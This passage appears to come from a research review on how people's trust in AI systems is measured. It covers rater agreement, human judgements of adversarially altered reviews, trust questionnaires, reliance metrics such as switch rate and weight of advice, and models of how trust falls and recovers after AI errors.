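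Researchers usually report how often raters agree, but a high percentage can be misleading. Faghih and colleagues report agreement of 92 to 98 per cent in their human check. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs, each marks 94 of them "same meaning", and they agree on 92. If each had handed out the same number of marks at random, they would still have agreed on about 89. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

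κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If each rater had marked half of the pairs "same meaning", chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 92 per cent would give a kappa of 0.84. Kappa can therefore be low because nearly all the paraphrases are good, so it is best to report it alongside the raw counts.

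Low agreement may also come from ambiguous items. If the original request is "Book a table for next Friday" and the paraphrase is "Book a table for this coming Friday", two careful raters can disagree because people use "next Friday" in two ways. A careless rater will disagree with the others on many items, including easy ones, whereas an ambiguous item will divide raters who agree on nearly everything else and who will probably give the same answers if asked again. A majority vote hides this ambiguity because it treats a 2–1 split like a unanimous verdict. Removing ambiguous items makes answers easier to compare, but it also removes the requests that a system is most likely to misunderstand.

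Human checks are most needed when a program alters text to cause errors. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) studied nine attacks that replace words in a text until a classifier changes its answer. These attacks are meant to keep the original meaning. The researchers showed 378 people short film and business reviews, some of them altered, and asked whether each was positive or negative.

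Participants gave the original label to 71.9 per cent of the altered reviews and 88.8 per cent of the unaltered ones. Every altered review had made a classifier switch to the opposite label, which the test counted as an error, but participants agreed with the classifier in about 28 per cent of these cases. They also disagreed with the original label on about 11 per cent of the unaltered reviews, so about 17 percentage points of the disagreement are attributable to the alterations.

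With two of the attacks, participants chose the original label only 55.4 per cent of the time, barely above chance, while with four others the results were statistically indistinguishable from those for unaltered text. The number of replaced words had no detectable relationship with whether participants chose the original label, so perturbation strength measured in words is a poor guide to whether the text kept its meaning.

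Keeping the label is also weak evidence that an altered review keeps its meaning. One attack preserved the label 86.8 per cent of the time, but participants who saw the original and altered reviews together gave the altered reviews only 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 4 for preserving meaning.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked whether the text seemed natural. Participants suspected a computer of altering 60.3 per cent of the altered reviews and 21.4 per cent of the originals. The questionnaire had told them that such alterations existed, so ordinary readers would probably be less suspicious. Unnatural text is weak evidence about the errors users will meet in everyday writing, though it can still be a fair test of a filter that no person supervises.

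### Misread requests and disputed scores

There is much less research on disagreement between users and systems about what the user asked. One source of evidence is the *repair turn*, a message in which a user tries to correct a conversation that has gone wrong. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) examines these in students' conversations with ChatGPT. One student asked it to interpret the issue of racism in a novel, but it instead answered whether the novel addressed racism, saying it had found no indication that it did.

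Repair turns are an imperfect measure of such misunderstandings. The study groups off-target answers with factual errors and self-contradictions, and a student who never notices that the system has misread a question has no reason to send a repair. A more direct method would have users write down what they want before they see the answer, then have raters judge whether the answer addresses it. The same record would help with agents that finish a task in a way the user did not want.

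Disagreement between users and automatic scorers is easier to measure, because both can judge the same outputs. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants reported that the attacks had introduced grammatical errors into 40.6 per cent of the altered reviews, while an automatic grammar checker found errors in only 17.7 per cent. People are not always right about grammar, so the checker may be the better test of whether a text follows grammatical rules. But its consistency makes it seem more reliable than it is for judging whether a text looks wrong to readers.

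Users can be more lenient than the scorer, since viewers sometimes take a robot's mistakes for successes. Researchers should therefore report both how many outputs only the scorer accepts and how many only users accept. If the scorer and users each accept 70 of 100 outputs, they could still disagree on as many as 60, with 30 accepted only by the scorer and 30 only by users.

### How users respond to conflicting answers

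Lee and colleagues tested what happens when people see the disagreement. They gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. After adjustment for other differences, people who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity about 0.16 standard deviations lower, a small drop.

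Comprehension, measured by three questions about the passages, did not fall with it. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, but a regression that adjusted for factors such as the share of correct passages estimated that conflict raised comprehension by about 0.13 standard deviations. Lee and colleagues suggest that conflict made people read more carefully.

That gain is doubtful. Two passages conflict exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the effect of conflict is hard to estimate separately after adjusting for the share of correct passages. The two are easier to separate with three passages, where the majority can be correct with or without a conflict, and in that analysis conflict had no significant effect on comprehension. Ratings of the AI's capacity fell with conflict in both analyses, so that result is more secure, at least for this one question.

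The participants' choices changed more than their ratings did. Each participant had answered the question before reading anything. Among those whose first answer differed from the AI's, 54 of 57 adopted the AI's answer when there was no conflict, but only 38 of 54 adopted the majority answer when one of three passages contradicted the other two. The contradiction did not make them better at judging which answer was correct. Of the 38 who started with the wrong answer, 11 rejected a correct majority, and of the 16 who started with the right answer, 5 rejected an incorrect one.

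Contradictions within a single answer had a more useful effect in a larger experiment. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system. Participants relied less on its wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. The researchers preregistered the study but did not assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions occurred naturally in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those 3 may have been less convincing for other reasons too. The comparison also covers only wrong answers, so it cannot show whether contradictions would have put people off right ones, as the conflicting passages did in the study by Lee and colleagues.

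Inconsistency of style may also affect trust. Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026), in *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, gave 31 graduate students at Purdue University verbal reasoning questions and a chatbot with prewritten replies. The replies switched between concise, lengthy, poorly organised and vague styles. Students who reported noticing more inconsistency also reported more damage to their trust (a correlation of 0.62), but noticing inconsistency had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their answers (0.07).

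Neither correlation is strong evidence. The trust question asked how much the inconsistencies had affected the student's trust, and a student who noticed none could hardly report much damage, so the wording of the questions partly explains the correlation with trust. Every student saw all four styles, so no group used a consistent chatbot for comparison. With only 31 students, the true correlation for accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4, which is too wide a range to conclude that performance was unaffected. The replies also did not disagree about facts, so the study concerns unpredictable presentation more than semantic disagreement.

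People can also mistake agreement for reliability. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had 19 participants each read a single GPT-4 answer to a question and, separately, two sets of ten answers to the same question. One set had similar passages highlighted. Trust scores did not differ significantly between the conditions, although a study this small could easily miss a real difference. In interviews, one participant said the similarity of the ten answers made the system seem reliable. Another said frequent disagreement would lower their trust, but also took the different facts in the answers as a sign that the system was knowledgeable.

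One question was a puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, who is the youngest in her family and has a brother. In the set without highlighting, eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family.

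## Measuring trust with questionnaires and behaviour

Srinivasaprasad and colleagues asked students to rate how much inconsistent answers damaged trust. Lee and colleagues collected ratings too, and also counted how many people adopted the AI's answer. Ratings and counts can give different results because people's opinion of a system is only one of their reasons for using it.

### Why trust needs something at stake

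Suppose a navigation app picks a good route on 95% of city trips but only 60% of country trips. These figures describe the app's *trustworthiness*, or how much it deserves trust for a given task. Trust is the driver's attitude toward the app. A driver who has only used the app in the city may trust it just as much in the country, where it deserves less trust. She may also rely on the app without trusting it if she is lost and has no map.

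Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, call this the most common definition in research on trust in AI. For Lee and See, trust is appropriate when it matches the system's trustworthiness. People who trust a system too much misuse it, and people who trust it too little don't use it when it would have helped them. Trust erosion after a robustness failure can therefore be good, as when a driver trusts her navigation app less on country lanes after it has sent her down two closed ones.

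Vulnerability is part of the definition of trust, so it matters whether participants in an experiment have something to lose. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) argue in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that trust becomes relevant only when a person is unsure that the system will perform well and risks something if it doesn't. Researchers have created such risks by paying performance bonuses or having participants plan a convoy's route under the threat of a simulated attack. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer to a trivia question she doesn't care about is probably judging how good the answer looks, not how much she trusts the chatbot.

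### The main questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire is by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable". To get a single score, researchers subtract each distrust rating from 8, then average all 12 numbers.

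McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested whether this score changes with a system's behaviour. Participants read short stories about AI systems, including an assistant that recommends phone plans. The average trust score was 3.38 when the assistant had previously recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data, and 2.83 when it had listed sponsored plans first without saying so. When the assistant behaved well, the averages were 5.03 and 5.09. Both kinds of failure lowered the score, so a researcher could not tell from the score alone whether the assistant was incompetent or biased.

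Some questionnaires separate these possibilities by asking about ability, benevolence and integrity, three grounds for trust from a 1995 model of trust within organisations. Ability is skill at the task, benevolence is wanting what is good for the user, and integrity is keeping to principles the user accepts. For the phone-plan assistant, respondents might rate whether it knows which plans suit them, whether it is on their side, and whether it ranks plans honestly. Kohn and colleagues note that people may not think of a machine as having benevolence or integrity. Lee and See's version for automation instead bases trust on how well the system performs, how it works and why someone built it.

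Failures caused by typos or bad light mostly concern the system's ability, and trust in that ability may also matter most for reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI, trust in the system's competence was the only dimension that significantly predicted reliance. The evidence is weak because the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.04) and the study tested several dimensions of trust.

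Twelve statements are too many to repeat after every failure, so McGrath and colleagues also tested a three-statement form about whether the respondent feels confident in the assistant, finds it reliable and can trust it. The short form's average score was 5.22 when the assistant had performed well and 2.66 when it had performed badly, a gap of 2.56 points. The gap on the full questionnaire was only 1.60 points, probably because some of its statements, such as "I am familiar with the system", have little to do with performance. Researchers therefore cannot compare a one-point fall on the short form with a one-point fall on the full one.

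Another objection is that many of these statements measure *perceived trustworthiness* instead of trust. A person can agree that a system is dependable without being willing to act on its advice. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire about acting on a particular piece of advice. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to generate 60 statements, then used automatic checks and experts' ratings to cut them to ten, including "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice". The short version has four statements. This wording is closer to the definition of trust but makes the questionnaire harder to use outside healthcare.

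### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Jian, Bisantz and Drury found correlations of about −0.95 between ratings of trust and distrust, and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues tested this conclusion for AI in a preregistered experiment with 1,485 US adults.

Each participant watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crossing without seeming to slow for a pedestrian. The good chatbot gave correct answers to simple questions, and the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. After each video, participants completed the 12-statement questionnaire, with "AI" in place of "system", and rated how risky the scene was. The average ratings were:

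| Video | Risk (0–100) | Trust (1–7) | Distrust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 8.3 | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 45.9 | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, safe driving | 39.3 | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, not slowing at the crossing | 89.2 | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The questionnaire clearly separated the good systems from the bad ones, but it was a poor guide to how severe a failure was. Participants thought the car's failure was far riskier than the chatbot's, but trust scores were about 2 for both.

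Scharowski and colleagues then used factor analysis to test how many underlying attitudes best explain the pattern of answers. Separate attitudes of trust and distrust explained the answers better than a single attitude, but still imperfectly. On one common measure of fit, which should be at least 0.95, the two-attitude model scored 0.952 and the single-attitude model scored 0.887. On another, which should be below 0.06, the two-attitude model scored 0.103 and the single-attitude model scored 0.157.

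The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, well short of the −1 expected of exact opposites. Trust also correlated more strongly with positive feelings (0.41) than distrust did (−0.17), whereas these two correlations would be the same size if distrust were simply trust reversed.

The wording may also have created the second attitude, because all the distrust statements are negative, and people sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but argue for separating trust from distrust on theoretical grounds. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but kept the single score because answers to all 12 statements were highly consistent.

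The practical argument for separate trust and distrust scores is stronger than the statistical one. A user who happily has a chatbot write poems but checks every reference it gives might rate every trust statement 6 and every distrust statement 6. A newcomer with no opinion of the chatbot might rate them all 2. Their single scores would be 4.3 and 3.7, both near the middle of the scale, even though only the first user has learned where the chatbot fails. Reporting separate averages for trust and distrust, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend, preserves this difference and requires no extra questions.

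The experiment is a limited test of trust because participants only watched staged scenes, had nothing to lose, and saw only blatant failures. A questionnaire that detects how an error as obvious as a brown sky affects trust may miss the effect of an occasional wrong date.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Behavioural studies usually ask a participant to answer a question, show her the system's advice, and let her answer again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures:

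agreement rate = final answers that match the system's ÷ all answers

switch rate = answers changed to match the system's ÷ first answers that differed from it

Suppose a user answers 20 yes/no questions. Her first answer matches the system's on 12 and differs on 8, and she switches on 4 of those 8. Her agreement rate is 16/20, or 80 per cent, and her switch rate is 4/8, or 50 per cent. If she had ignored the system, her agreement rate would still have been 60 per cent, so the switch rate is the better measure of its influence.

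For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a driver first guesses that a trip will take 40 minutes, the app estimates 60, and she settles on 45, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to her first guess. If the app had estimated 41 and she had settled on 44, the weight would be 4. If the app had estimated 40, the formula would divide by zero.

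Both the switch rate and the weight of advice require participants to give their own answer before they see the system's. People seldom write down an answer before asking a chatbot, and doing so may make them more attached to that answer. These measures may therefore understate how much people rely on a system in ordinary use.

### Good advice and bad advice

A high switch rate is desirable if the advice is right and harmful if it is wrong. Measures of *appropriate reliance* therefore count the two cases separately:

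relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the system's right answer ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the system was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the system was wrong

Suppose the system was right in 4 of the 8 disagreements above. If the user switched in exactly those 4 cases, she scores 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A user who switched in 2 of the cases where the system was right and 2 where it was wrong has the same switch rate, 50 per cent, but scores 0.5 on both measures. A user who always switches scores 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance.

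Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) switched to the AI's answer in 48 per cent of disagreements when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent. If their overall switch rate had fallen after a failure, separate rates for right and wrong advice would show whether they had become better at judging the advice or just more reluctant to take it.

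Researchers disagree about how to score cases where the user and the system make the same mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten took the traditional approach, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the user had already given the same wrong answer. Another ten used relative AI reliance and self-reliance, which leave such cases out because the advice did not change the answer. Leaving them out measures the advice's influence more cleanly, but it misses the harm when wrong advice reassures someone who might otherwise have checked.

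### When ratings and behaviour diverge

Kopka and colleagues compared trust ratings with behaviour directly. They gave 385 people a description of a patient's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or look after themselves. Participants then saw an AI's advice and chose again. Among the 146 whose first choice differed from the advice, scores on the questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury correlated with switching at only 0.24. The correlation was somewhat higher for the trust statements written for health advice, at 0.35, but the plausible ranges overlapped.

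These correlations may understate the link between trust and behaviour, because each person made only one decision, and a single decision can depend on many things besides trust. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's advice, but even there trust explained only about 18 per cent of the variation. By contrast, statistical models that included trust scores explained at least 70 per cent of the variation in what McGrath and colleagues' participants said they *would* do. Stating an intention about an imaginary phone-plan assistant has no consequences, and people who have just rated it highly may want to be consistent.

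Other research has found mixed results on whether trust ratings match behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong link between the two and others in which they diverged. Researchers in one of the latter studies coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions. Participants rated one assistant's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7 but still followed it in 61 per cent of final trials. Those who were less confident in their own answers were easier to persuade. They may have followed a poor adviser because they thought their own guesses were no better, which need not be irrational.

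Ratings can still be useful for comparing groups. In another of these experiments, a model that had been right about all four earlier questions persuaded 90 per cent of participants on the last one, while a model that had been right about only two persuaded 55 per cent. Participants also rated the first model as more reliable.

Availability also affects whether people use AI they criticise. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students criticised AI for hallucinations and weak mathematics but used it anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Interviews like these can reveal a reason why stated trust and use diverge, but not how common that reason is.

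Questionnaires and behavioural measures cannot replace each other. Ratings depend on memory and wording, and *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that many questionnaires mix trust as an attitude with trust as an intention. It also notes that two people can both choose to rely on a system while holding opposite views of it. Reliance also changes with workload, surroundings and risk, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*.

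Collecting both questionnaire and behavioural data helps researchers interpret a failure's effects. If trust ratings fall but reliance stays the same, users may have no good alternative and could leave as soon as one appears. If reliance falls but ratings do not, the task may have become easier to do by hand.

Researchers should also record whether participants check the AI's verdicts, because someone who accepts a verdict after checking it has the same switch rate as someone who accepts it blindly. In *Show me the evidence*, people with lower trust made more use of the underlying evidence, and one participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

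### Rel-A.I. and the option to look it up

In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected ratings and behaviour in a game that did not require participants to give their own answer first. Participants saw a trivia question and the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent or say that they would look the answer up later. Relying on the agent gained points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking the answer up scored zero. The *reliance rate* is the share of cases in which participants chose to rely on the agent.

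The points determine how confident a player should be before relying on the agent. If a right answer gains *g* points and a wrong one loses *l*, relying gains points on average only when the chance that the agent is right exceeds *l*/(*g* + *l*). This threshold is one half when *g* and *l* are equal, and two-thirds when *l* is twice *g*. Reliance rates from games with different points are therefore not directly comparable.

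One experiment had 50 participants play with two agents. The confident agent made 10 statements of high confidence and 20 of moderate confidence, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...". The unconfident agent made the same 20 moderate statements and 10 of low confidence. Participants rated the unconfident agent as less competent, at 2.45 out of 5 compared with 3.35, and fewer were willing to work with it again. But they relied on its moderate statements more often than on the confident agent's, by about five percentage points. This is probably because participants compared each statement with the agent's usual level of confidence, which made "I'm pretty sure" more reassuring from the unconfident agent.

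Over all 30 statements, participants relied on the confident agent about two-thirds of the time and on the unconfident one about two-fifths, so total reliance agreed with the ratings. The two measures differed only when identical statements were compared. A developer who changed how often a system expresses doubt could therefore change how people respond to unchanged wording.

In another experiment, adding greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised ratings of the agent's warmth by about 33 per cent on average but reliance by only 1.7 per cent. A researcher who measured only warmth would greatly overestimate the effect on behaviour.

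Hiding the answers let Zhou and colleagues isolate the effect of wording, but it also prevented participants from spotting implausible answers, which is one of the main ways users protect themselves. Participants also knew that their points did not affect their pay, unlike in betting games where people stake money on a system's answers. Looking something up took no effort, since they only had to say they would do it. A person with a deadline might rely on the same hesitant answer far more often. Replacing the participants with language models, as researchers have since tried, would not solve this problem.

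## Tracking trust through failure and recovery

A single questionnaire on Friday can't show how a user's trust changed during the week. A user who rates her trust in her assistant at 60 out of 100 may have lost a little trust every day, or she may have lost a lot on Tuesday, when the assistant double-booked her, and regained some since. The assistant's developer would want to know which of these happened.

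### Why one rating at the end is not enough

Suppose two users rate their trust after each of six tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp fall, then recovery | 80 | 80 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Steady decline | 80 | 76 | 72 | 68 | 64 | 60 |

Both users' last ratings are 20 points below their first, so comparing only those two ratings doesn't show how the users differ. But if both trends continued for two more tasks, the first user would be back at 80 and the second would be down to 52.

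Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) report in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that most research on trust in automation has relied on questionnaires at the end of an experiment, and they call a single rating a snapshot. They describe an early exception by Lee and Moray (1992), in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could set its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual control. Participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. A pump failed to respond properly on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray then modelled trust on each trial as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. Researchers who study *trust dynamics*, or how trust changes from one experience to the next, still start from the idea that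 earlier trust carries over.

Frequent ratings also let researchers compare the effects of single events. In *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017), 21 people inspected drinking glasses with the help of four simulated quality monitors, which were right 70, 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust fell by an average of 0.17 after one failure, 0.32 after two in a row and 0.58 after three. Four successes in a row raised it by only 0.20, and a fifth added almost nothing. A failure reduced trust less once participants had more experience of the monitor.

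Trust ratings interrupt the work, and some participants found 30 trials with each monitor too long. Yu and colleagues suggest asking after every third trial or inferring trust from reliance. Inferring it is riskier, because average trust and average reliance had practically no correlation over the 30 trials for the monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time.

A researcher can summarise repeated ratings as the *area under the trust curve*. For *n* equally spaced ratings, she averages each neighbouring pair, adds up the results and divides by the number of intervals, so that experiments of different lengths are comparable:

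*A* = Σ ½(*T*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ₊₁) / (*n* − 1)

The result is 54 for the sharp fall and 70 for the steady decline, so it distinguishes two histories with the same final rating. But it does not depend on the order of the ratings, so a user whose trust rose steadily from 60 to 80 would also score 70. It is therefore best to also report the lowest rating and how many tasks it took for trust to return to its earlier level.

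### Interrupted time series

An *interrupted time series* uses a person's own earlier behaviour to estimate what she would have done if the failure had not happened. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, applied it to a betting game in which a run of failures ended at question 15. Their equation for a player's bet on question *t* is:

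*u*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*I*ₜ + Σ φᵢ*u*ₜ₋ᵢ + Σ θⱼεₜ₋ⱼ + εₜ

- β₀ is the starting level of the bets.
- β₁ is the change from one question to the next, for example because players are learning the game.
- β₂ is the shift in bets after the failures. *I*ₜ is 0 up to question 15 and 1 from then on.
- φᵢ is how strongly a bet depends on the bet *i* questions earlier.
- εₜ is the part of a bet that the equation does not predict, and θⱼ is how much of the unpredicted part from *j* questions earlier carries over.

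If β₀ is 6 cents and β₁ is 0.02, and we ignore the carry-over terms, a β₂ of −1.4 would lower the expected bet on question 20 from 6.4 cents without the failures to 5.0 cents with them.

The equation applies the same shift to question 16 as to question 60, so it cannot measure recovery. Adding the term β₃(*t* − 15)*I*ₜ would allow the slope to change after the failures, as well as the level. If β₃ were 0.05, a drop of 1.4 cents would disappear after 28 questions. Researchers would still need a control group to rule out boredom as an explanation.

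### The betting game

In the game, a participant reads a question, an AI's answer and the AI's stated confidence. She says whether she thinks the answer is right and bets from 0 to 10 cents on that judgement. The screen then shows whether the AI was right, and she wins or loses her stake. Participants took an average of 6.7 minutes to complete all 60 rounds.

Dhuliawala and colleagues first tried real questions, but some participants looked up the answers to earn more. The team switched to invented questions that nobody could answer, so participants had to rely on the AI's stated confidence and their experience with the AI.

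A script produced the AI's answers. A normal answer had a 70 per cent chance of being right. Right answers came with a confidence between 45 and 85 per cent, and wrong ones between 20 and 55 per cent. The confidence was a useful clue but not strictly well calibrated, since every normal answer above 55 per cent was right. A player who accepted normal answers at 45 per cent or more and rejected the rest would judge about 91 per cent of normal answers correctly.

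The control group saw 60 normal answers. Two other groups saw 10 normal answers, then 5 misleading ones, then 45 more normal ones. The misleading answers were all wrong with 70 to 100 per cent confidence for the confidently wrong group, and all right with 10 to 40 per cent confidence for the underconfident group.

Players in the control group bet an average of 7 cents and judged 89 per cent of the answers correctly. Players in the confidently wrong group bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78 per cent correctly, and an interrupted time series analysis estimated the drop in bets at 1.4 cents. After question 15, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, the underconfident group 4.2 and the confidently wrong group 4.0, even though all three groups were seeing the same kind of answers.

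The AI's accuracy poorly explains these losses. Its expected accuracy was 70 per cent for the control group. The confidently wrong group could expect 55 × 0.7 = 38.5 right answers out of 60, or 64.2 per cent. The underconfident group could expect the same 38.5 plus the 5 right answers given with misleadingly low confidence, or 72.5 per cent. This group had the most accurate AI of the three, yet its players bet significantly less than the control group. In the first ten questions, answers with a confidence below 45 per cent had always been wrong, so players who had learned this would have bet against five right answers and lost. A standard calibration score does not explain the losses well either, since it barely differed between the groups because 5 answers out of 60 hardly change an average.

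These bets measure trust in a narrow sense. A player bets on her own judgement, so if she is sure the AI is wrong, she can bet the full 10 cents. A low bet means she is unsure how to interpret the AI's confidence, which is different from being unwilling to accept its answers.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Shift in bets (β₂, cents) | Earnings per question (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Correct judgements after question 40 |
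|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.3 | 6.8 | 92% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 88% |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 82% |
| 5 | −1.4 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 90% |
| 7 | −1.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 86% |
| 9 | −0.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 84% |

These earnings count from question 19, so they differ slightly from the earlier figures. The drop in bets after one bad answer could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). The drop was largest with five bad answers, but each group had only 27 to 39 players, so it is uncertain whether seven or nine lowered bets less. Earnings fell much further than bets, to little more than half the control group's.

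After question 40, players in the group with five bad answers were again judging answers almost as well as the control group, but they still bet 1.5 cents less. The overall figure of 78 per cent therefore exaggerates the lasting damage to their judgement. Their caution was reasonable, since they could not know whether the AI would have another bad run, but it cost them money once the AI was back to normal.

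Mistrust also spread to other kinds of question. In another experiment, the AI answered both maths and trivia questions but was confidently wrong about only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. A user who catches an assistant making arithmetic mistakes might therefore rely on it less for tasks it still does well.

The scripted AI limits how far these results apply to real systems. Its misleading answers came in a single block, players learned the truth after every bet, and the after-effect lasted only minutes. Users of a current language model can also read its reasoning and may spot a mistake whatever its stated confidence. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* comes closer to ordinary use because its 68 participants read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, but the researchers still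 inserted the error. A stronger test would use answers from a current model, whose own errors would probably be more scattered and harder to notice.

### Successes and failures with different weights

Past experience helps predict trust. In the betting game, a statistical model that knew only the AI's stated confidence missed a player's bet by an average of 2.9 cents, while one that also knew her history missed by 2.0 cents. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose an explicit rule for how experience changes trust. They represent trust as a *Beta distribution*, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β (unrelated to the coefficients in the time series). Roughly, α is the total weight of the user's good experiences and β the total weight of her bad ones. The predicted level of trust is the mean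 of the distribution:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds an amount *w*ₛ to α, and each failure adds an amount *w*𝑓 to β. Guo and Yang estimate the starting values and the two weights separately for each person. For most people, *w*𝑓 was larger than *w*ₛ.

Suppose a user starts with α = 8 and β = 2, and that a success adds 1 and a failure adds 3:

| Event | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
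| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Success | 9 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Failure | 9 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Success | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |

The failure lowers trust by about 0.18, and the next success restores less than 0.03. The user would need 14 successes in a row after the failure to return to 0.82. If the same user had already seen 90 successes and 10 failures, one more failure would lower her trust by less than 0.02, because α and β would already be large.

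Trust eventually settles at a level that depends on the system's reliability *r*, the share of tasks it does successfully:

long-run trust = *rw*ₛ / (*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*𝑓)

With the weights above, trust in a system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. Even after long use, a user with these weights would have less trust in the system than its success rate. This may be reasonable, because a failure may harm her more than a success helps her.

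Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. They gave the model each person's first ten ratings and then every tenth one. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model. With a new rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085, so the model's accuracy depends partly on frequent ratings. The model fit some people poorly. Some, whom Guo and Yang call oscillators, had trust that swung widely, and four participants almost always reported very low trust.

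The model's simplicity also causes problems. It only adds up successes and failures, so their order doesn't affect the final level of trust. In the example above, three failures in a row after the first success would lower trust by less each time (0.18, 0.11 and 0.08). But in the glass-inspection experiment, the third failure in a row lowered trust by 0.26, more than either of the first two. Runs of three failures must have been rare in that experiment, so the mismatch casts doubt on the model but doesn't refute it.

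A more serious problem for robustness failures is that the model assumes the system's reliability is constant and users know immediately whether each task succeeded. A change in conditions can make a reliable system unreliable, and users may not notice at once. Even if they did, the model predicts that experienced users would react slowly, because each new failure adds little to a long history. Real users might instead conclude that something had changed and give the recent failures more weight.

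The original model also does not cover users who hear about a failure from someone else. *TIP* (2023) extends it to teams in which people tell each other how much they trust a robot. Each person compares her own trust with a teammate's and adjusts it. The extended model could represent someone who stops using a tool after a colleague's bad experience, though it assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully.

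### Recovery through later success

After an isolated error, good performance can restore trust quickly. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, asked 208 people to evaluate 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust ratings fell after an error but soon recovered. Reliance fell only when the error came early, and it also recovered.

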